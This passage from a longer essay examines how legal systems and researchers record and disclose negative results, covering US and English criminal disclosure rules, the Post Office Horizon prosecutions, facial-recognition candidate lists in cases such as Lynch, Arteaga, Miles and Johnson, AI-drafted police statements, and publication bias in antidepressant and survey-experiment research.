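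The two lines of cases are hard to reconcile. Good faith does not excuse a prosecutor who forgets to disclose a laboratory report that clears the defendant, but it fully excuses police who carelessly let the sample rot so that no laboratory can produce the report. None of these cases requires an officer to write down an enquiry that found nothing. *Kyles* covers favourable facts that officers know but never wrote down, but a defendant will struggle to prove an unrecorded conversation years later. A duty to disclose is therefore weak without a duty to make and keep records, and may even give people a reason not to make them.

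Other rules and good practice fill part of the gap. Police Magazine's *Preserving and Disclosing Evidence* (2006), a guide by the prosecutor Devallis Rutledge, tells officers to report an eyewitness's failure to identify the suspect and to keep evidence when in doubt. It notes that discovery statutes may require more than the Constitution does.

### The English duty to record

In England and Wales the duty begins during the investigation. The UK Parliament's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* required the government to write a code under which the police must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry and record and keep what they learn. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) specifies that those lines of inquiry may point towards or away from the suspect.

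*Negative information* is the fact that an enquiry found nothing. The Code's rule is "If it may be relevant it must be recorded." Its example is a number of people who were in a particular place at a particular time and say they saw nothing unusual. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* repeats this example and adds three more: a finger-mark from a crime scene that the police can't identify as a known suspect's; any other failure to match a sample from the scene with one from the accused; and a security camera that did not record the crime, the place or the suspect in a way that fits the prosecution's case.

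In the camera example, a record should distinguish a null result, where the camera filmed the only door all night and never showed the suspect, from a failed query, where the camera was broken. An entry reading "CCTV: nothing" could mean either, so a useful record has to describe the search as well as its result.

The threshold for recording is deliberately low. Information may be relevant if it has some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the circumstances, unless it is "incapable of having any impact on the case". Officers must record it when they obtain it or as soon as practicable afterwards. They must keep it until prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone and, if someone is charged, until the case ends. After a conviction, they must keep it for at least six months and, if the sentence is custodial, at least until release, with extensions for a pending appeal.

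Even this might not have helped Youngblood. He was paroled in 1998, when the English minimum retention period could have ended, and the test that cleared him came two years later.

Next, a disclosure officer, who may also be the investigator, prepares a schedule of *unused material*, which is relevant material that the prosecution holds but does not rely on at trial. The officer describes each item in enough detail for the prosecutor to decide whether to inspect it. The officer also certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, all the relevant material retained has been revealed to the prosecutor. The prosecutor then marks on the schedule whether each item meets the test for disclosure.

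That test covers anything that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of assisting the defence. It is easier to meet than the American test, because nobody has to predict the verdict. When prosecutors disclose material under the Act, they must also give the defence the schedule of non-sensitive items. A defence lawyer who reads "fingerprint comparison, no match" there can ask for the report. The disclosure officer must review the retained material again after the defence explains its case, because an item that seemed useless before may now matter.

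Phones and computers can hold far more than anyone can read, so the Crown Prosecution Service allows the police to search or sample digital material. The police must record why they chose their approach, describe the extent and manner of the examination, and justify it to the defence. The *Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure* (2022) sets out the principles, and the Attorney General's Office revised its guidance on digital material in 2024. These rules are close to what the proposal in the first section would require of an AI search, but they don't require an estimate of recall.

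The system also has gaps. The Code doesn't require a schedule when the police expect a guilty plea and the charge is either less serious or one that either level of criminal court can try. Officers don't have to make speculative enquiries of outsiders who might hold relevant material. A breach of the Code does not in itself make an officer liable to criminal or civil proceedings.

The two models compare as follows at the four steps between a failure and a decision.

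| Step | US constitutional rule | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | No general duty to record an enquiry that found nothing | Police must record negative information that may be relevant |
| Retaining | Losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if police acted in bad faith | Police must keep relevant material for set minimum periods |
| Disclosing | Prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence if it is material | Prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence, with a schedule of other non-sensitive material |
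| Relying | A conviction stands unless the defence proves a violation | Courts must take a breach into account where it is relevant, but a breach does not automatically exclude evidence |

Neither model includes a general reliance condition. English law once had a similar condition for computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. This requirement became something of a formality. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission, and the courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

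### The Horizon prosecutions

That presumption did great damage in the Post Office cases. From 1999, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once. (The 2020 Code says that the victim of an alleged crime must not serve as its disclosure officer.)

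Much of the evidence against Horizon was already on record. Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in the system and how to deal with them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser used this log and other technical records to find that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He concluded that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

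In the autumn of 2010, Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had produced wrong figures at about 60 branches. A Fujitsu report on the bug reached the Post Office's lawyers days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, but her defence did not receive it. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

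To challenge the presumption, defendants needed evidence that Horizon made mistakes, but the best evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. The 1996 Act required investigators outside the police to have regard to the Code, so the Post Office could not claim that it had no responsibility for disclosure. But the schedule of unused material depends on the investigator being honest and curious, and it may never include a log held at a supplier's office.

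A duty to disclose can discourage record-keeping. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, learned that someone had ordered the destruction of minutes from the Post Office's regular calls about Horizon problems. He also reported that staff had been told, in effect, that they would not have to disclose what they did not minute. He advised the Post Office that it had a duty to record and retain this information. Under the American constitutional cases alone, it would have been harder to identify a rule that the missing minutes broke.

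From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption that a computer works. It focused on evidence that software generates, and proposed to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and breath-test readings. The call for evidence did not itself change the law. If the presumption goes, defendants will benefit only if someone has kept the system's error records, because courts will still need a way to find out whether the computer worked.

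### How often people comply

Nobody knows how often prosecutors withhold evidence they should disclose. The best-known American figures come from a study led by the law professor Samuel Gross, *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2021), which examined the first 2,400 exonerations in a national register. The UCI School of Social Ecology, in *government misconduct cause most wrongful convictions*, reports that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of the cases, or about 1,060. This was the most common kind of misconduct.

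This is strong evidence that concealment contributes to wrongful convictions, but it doesn't show how often officials conceal evidence in criminal cases, or even in wrongful convictions. Suppose officials concealed evidence in 20% of wrongful convictions, and those cases were four times as likely as the rest to end in exoneration, because discovering hidden evidence gives a court a reason to reopen a case. Half of all exonerations would then involve concealment. Exonerations could also understate the rate of concealment, since well-hidden evidence may never come to light. Gross says most wrongful convictions are never discovered.

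In *Making It Fair* (2017), the English inspectorates of the police and the Crown Prosecution Service examined ordinary Crown Court files and found that police schedules were routinely poor. Officers rarely drew prosecutors' attention to material that might help the defence, and prosecutors often failed to challenge bad schedules. In early 2018, after several rape cases collapsed, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed 3,637 cases of rape and serious sexual assault. In 47 of them (1.3%), it had stopped the case and identified concerns about disclosure.

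The 1.3% counts only cases in which somebody noticed a problem and prosecutors then dropped the charges, so it misses unnoticed failures and cannot measure compliance. The inspectors' method was better because they read files that nobody had singled out as faulty, much as a reviewer samples a discard set. But they could judge only what the files contained, and an interview that an officer never wrote down would not appear there. The English duty to record negative information is a better rule than the American one, but there is no good evidence that the police usually obey it.

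### How far the comparison with AI holds

The duty to disclose exists largely because of the state's power over the accused. A prosecutor can ask a court to imprison someone, and has police officers, laboratories and legal powers of search that few defendants can match. *Bagley* describes the disclosure rule as a limited departure from a system in which each side finds its own evidence. The prosecutor owes more than an ordinary opponent because the government's interest is supposed to be justice rather than victory. *Kyles* adds that only the prosecution can know what it has not disclosed.

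A police face search has all of these features. The suspect can't rerun the search on the police database, and may not know it took place. Governments that use AI to flag benefit claims, tax returns or visa applications hold similar power, even where the penalty is lost income rather than prison. The argument for recording negative information applies to these uses almost unchanged.

The case for disclosure also applies to some private organisations. The Post Office prosecuted under a right that any private person in England has, yet its prosecutions, which relied on a computer's output, ruined hundreds of people. An employer cannot imprison someone whom an AI system flags for theft, but it can dismiss them, and it may be the only one who can see the system's errors. The employee's claim to disclosure is similar to a criminal defendant's, but weaker.

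The scans of curl described earlier differ from a criminal case because Anthropic had no power over the maintainers, who were free to ignore its reports and use other scanners, and nobody was accused of anything. The maintainers still had a good security reason to want to know what the scans had missed, but the argument from defendants' rights doesn't apply to them. A hospital patient with a clear scan is in between, because the patient depends on the hospital and can't check the result, but the hospital isn't trying to prove a case against anyone.

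A company that tests its own AI model for dangerous abilities resembles a prosecutor in that it may want to publish the favourable results and is the only one that knows about the others. But the people at risk are the public, who have no defence lawyer to read the schedule and no judge who can order the company to produce a missing item. Without a lawyer and a judge, even the English rules would depend on the company's goodwill.

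Criminal disclosure mostly concerns false positives. It helps a defendant show that the police have the wrong person, but it doesn't require the police to estimate how many offenders they failed to catch. It is therefore a good model for testing whether an AI system's finding is real, but very little help in deciding whether the system missed anything. An operator checking for misses needs the sampling and planted targets that document reviewers and software testers use.

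The volume of records is a smaller problem for software than for physical evidence. The majority in *Youngblood* worried about making the police keep everything, which is a fair concern when evidence must be refrigerated, but software can log every query automatically. The Ministry of Justice's Code already lets officers list bulky material in blocks, by quantity and general description, as long as they list separately any item that might meet the test for disclosure. An operator who ran a thousand scans could write one entry for 900 completed scans that found nothing, another for 80 that crashed, and a separate entry for each of the 20 that contradicted the reported finding. Privacy is a harder problem, because a log of failed face searches may contain photographs of people whom the police never had reason to suspect. The Code has officers remove personal details from similar material before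 they disclose it, but removing the faces would make a face search difficult to check.

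## AI searches in criminal cases

Courts have started to apply disclosure rules to AI, mostly in cases where the police used facial recognition to find a suspect. Prosecutors often argue that there is little to disclose because the search was only a lead and a person later identified the defendant. Whether they are right depends on what a face search produces and how much of it the police ignore.

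### What a face search produces

The police start with a *probe*, a picture of someone they want to identify, such as a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a long series of numbers and compares them with the numbers stored for each photograph in a database of, say, mugshots or driving licences. It gives every photograph a similarity score and returns a *candidate list* of possible matches, ranked by score, highest first. An analyst looks through the list and, if someone on it resembles the person in the probe, sends that person's name to the detective.

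The length of the candidate list depends on the search settings. If an agency asks for the top 50 candidates, it gets 50 even when the culprit isn't in the database. If it sets a minimum score instead, the list may be short or empty. A detective who receives one name can't tell whether only one photograph reached the minimum or the analyst rejected 49 others.

Large databases contain many lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly scores one photograph in a million above the minimum score, and the database holds ten million photographs of different people. Each search will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. A high score is good evidence that the suspect looks like the person in the probe, but several other people may look just as much like that person.

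The other candidates can therefore help the defence, since one of them may live near the scene or have committed similar crimes. The scores are useful too. If the defendant scored 0.92 and the next candidate 0.61, the software separated them clearly, but if the top 20 candidates all scored between 0.70 and 0.72, it barely distinguished them. If the defendant ranked 30th, a defence lawyer will want to ask the analyst why they rejected the 29 people ranked higher.

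An empty search can help even more. Suppose the other evidence suggests an 80% chance that the defendant is the culprit, and the police search a database that includes the defendant's photograph. With a clear probe, the software lists the true culprit 90% of the time and any particular innocent person 1% of the time. If the defendant isn't on the list, the chance of guilt falls from 80% to about 29%. If the probe is so blurred that the software would list the culprit only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 74%. If the database doesn't include the defendant, the empty result has no bearing on guilt. The defence can't use an empty search without knowing which database the police searched, who was in it and how well the software handles pictures of that quality.

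The police usually show the chosen photograph to a witness. The witness's agreement is less independent than it sounds, because the software has already picked out someone who looks like the culprit, and the same resemblance may mislead the witness.

### From Lynch to Miles

In 2015 undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they didn't know, and one of them photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the picture through facial recognition software, which returned photographs of several people. She gave the detectives the name of one of them, Willie Lynch. The software had put one star next to Lynch's photograph, and the analyst later said she didn't know how many stars were possible.

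Lynch said the police had the wrong man, but the state never gave him the other photographs. The jury convicted him and he received eight years in prison. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court rejected his claim under *Brady*. The court reasoned that Lynch could not show that the other people on the list resembled him, or therefore that their photographs would have supported his defence. It added that the jurors had compared the detectives' pictures with Lynch himself.

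The argument about resemblance is circular, since Lynch couldn't describe photographs that the state had not given him. A judge could have solved the problem by ordering the state to produce the list and looking at it. The argument about the jurors is stronger, but it assumes that they would have been just as confident after seeing four or five other men who looked like the dealer.

A New Jersey court took the opposite view in 2023. After an armed robbery at a shop in 2019, local police sent a still from the shop's video to a state intelligence centre, which searched for the face and found no match. The centre offered to try again with a better picture, but the police instead sent the video to New York City's police department, where a detective took a new still, ran another search and suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked Arteaga's photograph. The New Jersey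 centre's failure to find a match is the kind of negative information that the English Code tells officers to record. How far it helped Arteaga depends on whether his photograph was in the state's database and how bad the first still was.

In *State v. Arteaga*, the trial judge refused to order the state to disclose details of the facial recognition technology. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered the state to hand over 13 kinds of information. They included the software's name and version, the original probe photo and any edited copies, the full candidate list with ranks and scores, the size and source of the database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. The state also had to disclose the software's error rates, including how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. That rate is close to what a defendant needs to interpret a search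 that found nothing. None of the 13 items was a log of such searches, although the edited probe photos might reveal some of them.

New Jersey's highest court reconsidered the list in the case of Tybear Miles, whom a grand jury had charged with murder after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. According to the official summary of the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a confidential informant watched surveillance footage from near the scene and identified two people by their nicknames. According to Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops*, the informant then gave the police the Instagram account of a man known as "Fat Daddy", and they ran pictures from it through facial recognition software, which matched them with Miles's mugshot. The informant then confirmed that the man in the mugshot was "Fat Daddy".

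The State of New Jersey told the court in its *Appellant's response to amicus brief* (2026) that it had already given Miles the investigation report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate list. The trial judge still ordered it to produce the same 13 items as in *Arteaga*. *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026) recounts that the Appellate Division declined to hear an appeal, but the Supreme Court heard it, upholding part of the order and reversing the rest.

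The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 24 June 2026. Prosecutors must disclose that the police used facial recognition but don't have to hand over proprietary material such as source code, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*. The Jersey Vindicator reports that judges must now decide disclosure requests case by case instead of applying a fixed list, although defendants should generally receive basic information about the system.

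A good argument for flexibility is that searches play different roles. In *Arteaga*, the probe showed the robber, so a false match could send the wrong person to prison. In *Miles*, the probe showed someone the informant had already picked out, and the software only supplied a legal name. If the informant was wrong about who was in the surveillance footage, even a perfect face search would have led to the wrong man. The software's error rate matters less in *Miles* than the informant's reliability.

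But with a fixed list, the police also know what to keep. An analyst who runs a search today can't know which details a judge will order the state to disclose in two years. If the analyst saves only the name of the best match, a later order to produce the other candidates may be impossible to obey. New Jersey's legislature could decide what police must save, but *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the sponsors of bills on police AI still wanted to learn how officers used it before choosing safeguards.

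### When the police keep only an email

In a Maryland case, the police appear to have kept almost nothing. On 18 February 2023 a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville of about $200 and punched the sales assistant, whose six-year-old daughter was with her. A detective took a still from the shop's cameras. Three days later an officer watching Craig Johnson's home saw a man who resembled the robber in the still. That day the detective obtained a warrant, searched the house and arrested Johnson. He seized trainers that he thought matched the robber's but did not find the robber's distinctive jacket or jeans.

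Johnson spent the next year in jail without knowing why the police had suspected him. His lawyer had asked for the evidence early on, but prosecutors didn't mention facial recognition until 12 February 2024, eight days before the trial. When the defence asked for details, it received a three-page email that someone had sent to the detective on the day of the arrest. The email contained the still, Johnson's licence photograph, his mugshot and some information about him. It didn't list any other candidates or identify the software.

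Prosecutors said Johnson was the only result, that no other document existed and that they didn't know which program the police had used. They had known about the search for a year, but apparently thought they didn't need to disclose it because they wouldn't mention it at trial. The judge agreed that this broke Maryland's disclosure rules but offered only to postpone the trial. Johnson refused because he would probably have stayed in jail until the new date. The sales assistant, who had not identified him before the trial, told the jury she was 100% certain he was the robber. The jury convicted him, and he received 15 years, with all but five suspended.

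In *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland* (August 2025), the Appellate Court of Maryland reversed the trial judge's refusal to dismiss the case. The court rejected the argument that the AI search was harmless because the jury never heard about it. That search was the only thing that had connected Johnson to the robbery, and it led to the surveillance, which led to the search of his house and his arrest. Without the name of the software or a list of other candidates, his lawyer couldn't challenge any of these steps.

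The court held that a postponement would not have helped because the prosecution had nothing more to give him. On appeal, the prosecution suggested that someone must know which program the police had used. The court declined to speculate, since prosecutors had said at trial that no further information existed.

Johnson also argued that the late disclosure violated *Brady*. The court could not decide this because the prosecution had provided so little about the search that nobody could tell whether the missing information would have helped him. Lynch faced much the same problem and lost. Johnson won because Maryland's disclosure rules, unlike *Brady*, don't require a defendant to show that the undisclosed information was favourable. He only had to show that its absence had surprised him and left him unable to prepare a defence.

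The court also did not have to find that the police had acted in bad faith, which the federal constitutional rule on lost evidence would have required. It said the trial judge could have considered barring all evidence that the search had led to if the prosecution had admitted destroying the information. That would in effect be a reliance condition, and it would have removed nearly all of the case against Johnson. It might have removed very little if a witness had recognised him before the search.

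The court was particularly worried about facial recognition because of past mistakes. It mentioned Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland police arrested in 2022 after a false match and who spent nine days in jail. The real culprit was seven inches shorter and 20 years younger. The court also warned that AI could "hallucinate evidence", as chatbots invent legal citations. This comparison isn't very good, because a face search picks from photographs of real people and cannot make up a suspect. Its typical mistake is to choose the wrong person, which is why the other candidates matter.

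*Johnson* is an unreported opinion, so it does not bind other courts, though lawyers may cite it for its reasoning if they follow the citation rules. The rule it applies covers identification "by a State's witness", but the court did not have to decide whether software counts as a witness because the prosecution admitted the violation. The decision did not establish that Johnson was innocent. He had asked for a dismissal without prejudice, which normally allows prosecutors to bring the charge again.

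A Maryland statute would have helped Johnson, but it took effect in October 2024, after his trial. It requires prosecutors to disclose whether the police used facial recognition, which systems and databases they used, and the results that led to further investigation. It also bars the police from relying on a match alone to establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest or a search warrant.

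Johnson would at least have learned the name of the software. But "results that led to further investigation" would naturally exclude the candidates the police ignored and the searches that found nothing, though a judge could treat the whole candidate list as one result. The requirement for additional evidence is also weaker than it sounds. An officer saw that Johnson resembled the robber, but the software had chosen him for that resemblance.

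### AI review of seized files

A defendant singled out by a face search wants to know about the other possible suspects. When a case depends on seized phones and computers, the defendant worries instead that nobody has noticed a helpful message among hundreds of thousands. As AI takes over more of the reading, that risk increasingly depends on the system's recall, the share of relevant messages it finds.

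The British government set out its plans for England and Wales in July 2026 in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), a response to two reviews. Jonathan Fisher, a barrister, made 45 recommendations about disclosure in March 2025, and Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, made ten more in February 2026 as part of a wider review of the criminal courts. The pressure for change comes partly from the amount of data, as the police may have around 20,000 devices awaiting analysis at any time.

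The government accepts Fisher's recommendation that a person need not read every item. It will amend the Code under the 1996 Act so that technology can help find relevant material, pick out what might meet the disclosure test and review it. This seems reasonable, because people also miss a lot, as the junior lawyers in Redgrave's test did, and a police officer reading the 40,000th message on a phone may do no better.

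In return, the government promises a protocol for police, prosecutors and other agencies that will "establish expectations for testing, assurance and recordkeeping". The protocol is meant to make the use of AI auditable and open to effective scrutiny. A new forum, with one group that includes judges and defence lawyers, will agree on measures of accuracy. The government gives no date for the protocol and doesn't say which records operators must keep.

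The choice of measure will matter. Suppose a phone contains 500,000 messages, of which 100 would help the defence. A system that flags nothing is right about 499,900 of them, so its accuracy is 99.98%, but its recall, the share of helpful messages it finds, is zero. The government's paper refers repeatedly to accuracy but never calls for an estimate of how much helpful material a system misses.

Fisher also wanted prosecutors in Crown Court cases to record the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality. They would add this to the *disclosure management document*, which they already prepare to explain how they are handling the material. An officer would also certify that the tool had been set up correctly and operated competently. The government agrees in principle to expand the document, but it prefers to describe technology "through reference to organisational wide assurance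 processes, rather than individual officer certification".

Few officers can judge whether a language model works, and a signature from one who can't would become a formality, like the one England once required for computer evidence. But an organisation's tests can't show what happened in a particular case. A tool with a recall of 95% on formal English emails may do much worse on teenagers' slang or messages in Polish, and even a good tool will miss things if an officer types in the wrong dates. A log of the instructions, the files searched and any errors would reveal such problems without requiring the officer to vouch for the model.

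The government also plans to test AI that helps write the schedule of unused material. Leveson recommended using it to summarise the items. This could improve police schedules, which are often poor, but it creates another way to miss something. If the AI finds a useful message but describes it blandly, the defence may never ask to see it.

### What a defendant could ask for

Suppose an accountant on trial for fraud says a manager approved the payments by text message. The prosecution's AI has searched 500,000 messages and flagged 4,000, and the approval is not among them. The accountant suspects the AI missed it.

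The accountant's lawyer could begin with the disclosure management document, which should explain how the prosecution searched the messages, and could object if it is vague. Under Fisher's proposal for an "intensive disclosure regime" in complex cases, prosecutors would have to describe in full how they had configured and operated the technology, and a judge could order more detail. The government has committed only to exploring a pilot.

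The most useful request would probably be for another search. The Attorney General's Guidelines already encourage the defence to propose search terms. Leveson recommends going further by letting the defence propose terms for searching the unused material, subject to the judge's decision, and requiring the prosecution to disclose the results. The government accepts the principle that the defence should have tools to scrutinise disclosure decisions. But it says more work is needed on timing, proportionality and how the proposal would work with AI, and it leaves the details to judges and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules.

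A keyword search could also miss the message, because the manager may have written "fine by me" instead of "approved". A language model could instead look for any message in which a manager appears to agree to a payment. The prosecution could run this request over all 500,000 messages, including those the AI had previously rejected, and record the exact instruction and the number of results. The lawyer would then know what the search had looked for, even if it found nothing.

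The lawyer could also ask the prosecution to read a random sample of the discard set. The government's plans do not give the defence a right to this, and it would be of limited help. Suppose the AI has found 90 of the 100 helpful messages, leaving ten among the 496,000 it rejected. A sample of 2,400, about the size used in many commercial lawsuits, has only a 5% chance of containing even one of them. In a commercial case the parties may accept that a search will miss a tenth of the relevant documents, but here a single missed message could decide whether the accountant goes to prison. A better test would be for the prosecution to add 50 varied examples of informal approval to a copy of the data and see how many the AI found.

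As a last resort, the defence can ask a judge to order disclosure under the 1996 Act. The accountant must have reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds something it should have disclosed. Someone who remembers a particular message may be able to meet this test, but it will be much harder for someone who knows only that AI systems miss things, because a general suspicion doesn't point to any specific document. The request would be far stronger if the planted-message test showed that the AI missed 20 of the 50 approvals.

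The government also wants the rules committee to consider limits on late applications. Judges would take account of the reasons for the delay, the disruption to the trial and how far the defence engaged with the disclosure management document. Limits would discourage tactical requests, but they could also penalise a defendant who learned of a weakness in the software only shortly before the trial. Judges could avoid this by treating the late release of test results as a good reason for delay.

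### Statements and reports written by AI

Police also use AI to write, and the records that matter then are the officer's instructions to the AI and the earlier drafts. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that police forces in England and Wales were told in June 2026 to stop using AI tools for court statements and some other criminal justice work. Several forces had begun to use commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them. The pause covers only some uses of generative AI. Police.AI, the national centre whose head called for caution, is developing tools to prepare case files and hopes to introduce them nationally in 2027.

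AI can invent facts. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting football supporters, and Copilot described disorder at a match that never took place. An officer can check such a claim against the original source. But Simon Thorne, a lecturer in computing, warns in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026) that asking the AI how it reached an answer doesn't create an audit trail, because the explanation may also be generated text. Thorne suggests that defence lawyers ask for a complete record of the interaction.

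A case from September 2026 shows how useful such a record can be. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to wounding or injuring someone, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property. A police officer had given Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for a statement that would meet the test for a higher category of harm. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the officer told Copilot to aim for "the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep.

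The Court of Appeal called this deplorable and said that no criminal case should rely on a statement prepared in this way. It did not reduce Gibson's 44-month sentence, because the sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually described. The finished statement was recognisably overwritten, and the prompt also showed that the officer was trying to get a longer sentence.

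The same question could arise in more serious cases. Police are reviewing several rape convictions after allegations that a detective in Derbyshire used an AI chatbot to prepare paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the police watchdog was investigating the detective for alleged gross misconduct. The allegations remain unproven. If the chatbot's logs survive, they should make it much easier to establish what happened.

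The English Code already requires the police to keep draft witness statements that differ from the final version. It predates these tools and doesn't mention prompts, though the prompt in Gibson's case would surely count as relevant material. An explicit rule would still help, since an officer may not think of a conversation with a chatbot as a draft.

California has gone further with police reports. Since January 2026, its police have had to disclose when they used AI to write a report and keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also record who used the AI and which audio or video it drew on. A defence lawyer can then compare the AI's first account with the officer's final one. But the law requires police to keep only the first draft and the final report, so an officer could still generate five versions and submit the most convenient one without keeping all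 the others.

Such laws matter because some companies designed their products not to save drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, did not save its original drafts. An Axon manager had explained that the company wanted to spare its customers disclosure problems. AI-written reports are spreading nonetheless. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) reports that officers in New Jersey towns including Mount Holly and Eastampton now use AI to draft incident reports.

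Liberty, a British civil rights group, wants a much broader rule. One demand in its *Demand Limits on Police AI* is "If you can't audit it, you can't use it", which would require a clear, traceable record for every police use of AI. The rule would have helped Johnson, whose accusers couldn't even name the software. It would not have been enough in Gibson's case, where the officer's instructions to Copilot were clear and the statement still reached the sentencing judge.

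## What research on unpublished results shows

Nobody knows how often the police leave a failed search out of a case file, because outsiders have no list of the searches. Medicine and the social sciences have better figures because, in a few cases, an organisation listed a set of studies before their results were known, and researchers later checked which ones were published in journals. These checks measure how misleading a body of findings becomes when people can leave out null results. The evidence on remedies is weaker, since most of it compares an earlier period with a later one, or researchers who chose a new way of publishing with those who didn't.

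### The file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its usual name. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, describes an extreme case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Every published study would then report an effect that doesn't exist, even if every researcher had done the work correctly.

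Because nobody can tell how many studies go unreported, Rosenthal asked how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a published finding. Each study has a z-score, which is its result divided by its standard error. If there is no real effect, the score exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. The combined score for several studies is the sum of their scores divided by the square root of the number of studies. Ten published studies with an average score of 2.06 therefore have a combined score of 20.6/√10, or 6.5, which is far above 1.645. If there are also X hidden studies with an average score of zero, the combined score is 20.6/√(10 + X), which falls to 1.645 when X is about 147. A reader may reasonably doubt that so many hidden studies exist.

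This is too reassuring, because an average of 2.06 is what we should expect if the effect doesn't exist and journals publish only scores above 1.645. The unpublished studies would then average about −0.11 instead of zero, because journals published all the highest scores. With that correction, about 62 unpublished studies are enough to overturn the finding, and there would be 190 in Rosenthal's extreme case. The published studies can't settle the question without a guess about the unpublished ones, just as a scanner's hits aren't enough to estimate what it missed.

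### What a complete list reveals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a list of drug trials that lets researchers check which results went unpublished instead of guessing. A company that wants approval for a drug must register the trials it intends to rely on, state beforehand how it will analyse them, and later submit the results and raw data. The FDA therefore sees the failures as well as the successes. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals. They counted a trial as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had beaten a placebo on the main outcome chosen beforehand.

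| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. Of the trials in the FDA's files, 51% were positive.

The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured this by the effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.41 in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's files, an inflation of 32%. Using the FDA's figures for only the published trials gives an effect size of 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 came from the way the journals reported the trials they published. In 11 articles the planned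 main outcome was not significant, so the articles highlighted a different result, and nine of them omitted the planned result altogether. A rule that only required every trial to be published would have left much of the distortion in place.

Antidepressants still did better than placebos on the full evidence. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, the full evidence's effect size of 0.31 means that a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on the placebo about 59% of the time, compared with 61% for the published effect size of 0.41. That is a small difference for someone deciding whether to take an antidepressant. The inflation matters more to a doctor choosing between two of them, because it ranged from 11% to 69%, depending on the drug.

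Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could answer this question for a different set of studies, using the archive of TESS, an American programme that funds survey experiments on representative samples of the public. Reviewers assess each proposal before the survey takes place, and TESS requires an adequate sample, so a null result is unlikely to mean that the study was badly designed or too small.

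Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. About 60% of those with strong results were published, but only 20% of those with null results were. The researchers who ran the experiments never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor. More than half of the null results they did write up were published. Among all the studies that were written up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to the chance of publication.

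Journals may still share the blame. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they gave up because they thought it had no chance of publication. Another two did not find their effect in the TESS survey but later published papers supporting the same hypothesis with smaller and less representative samples, and readers of those papers couldn't know that a better test had already failed.

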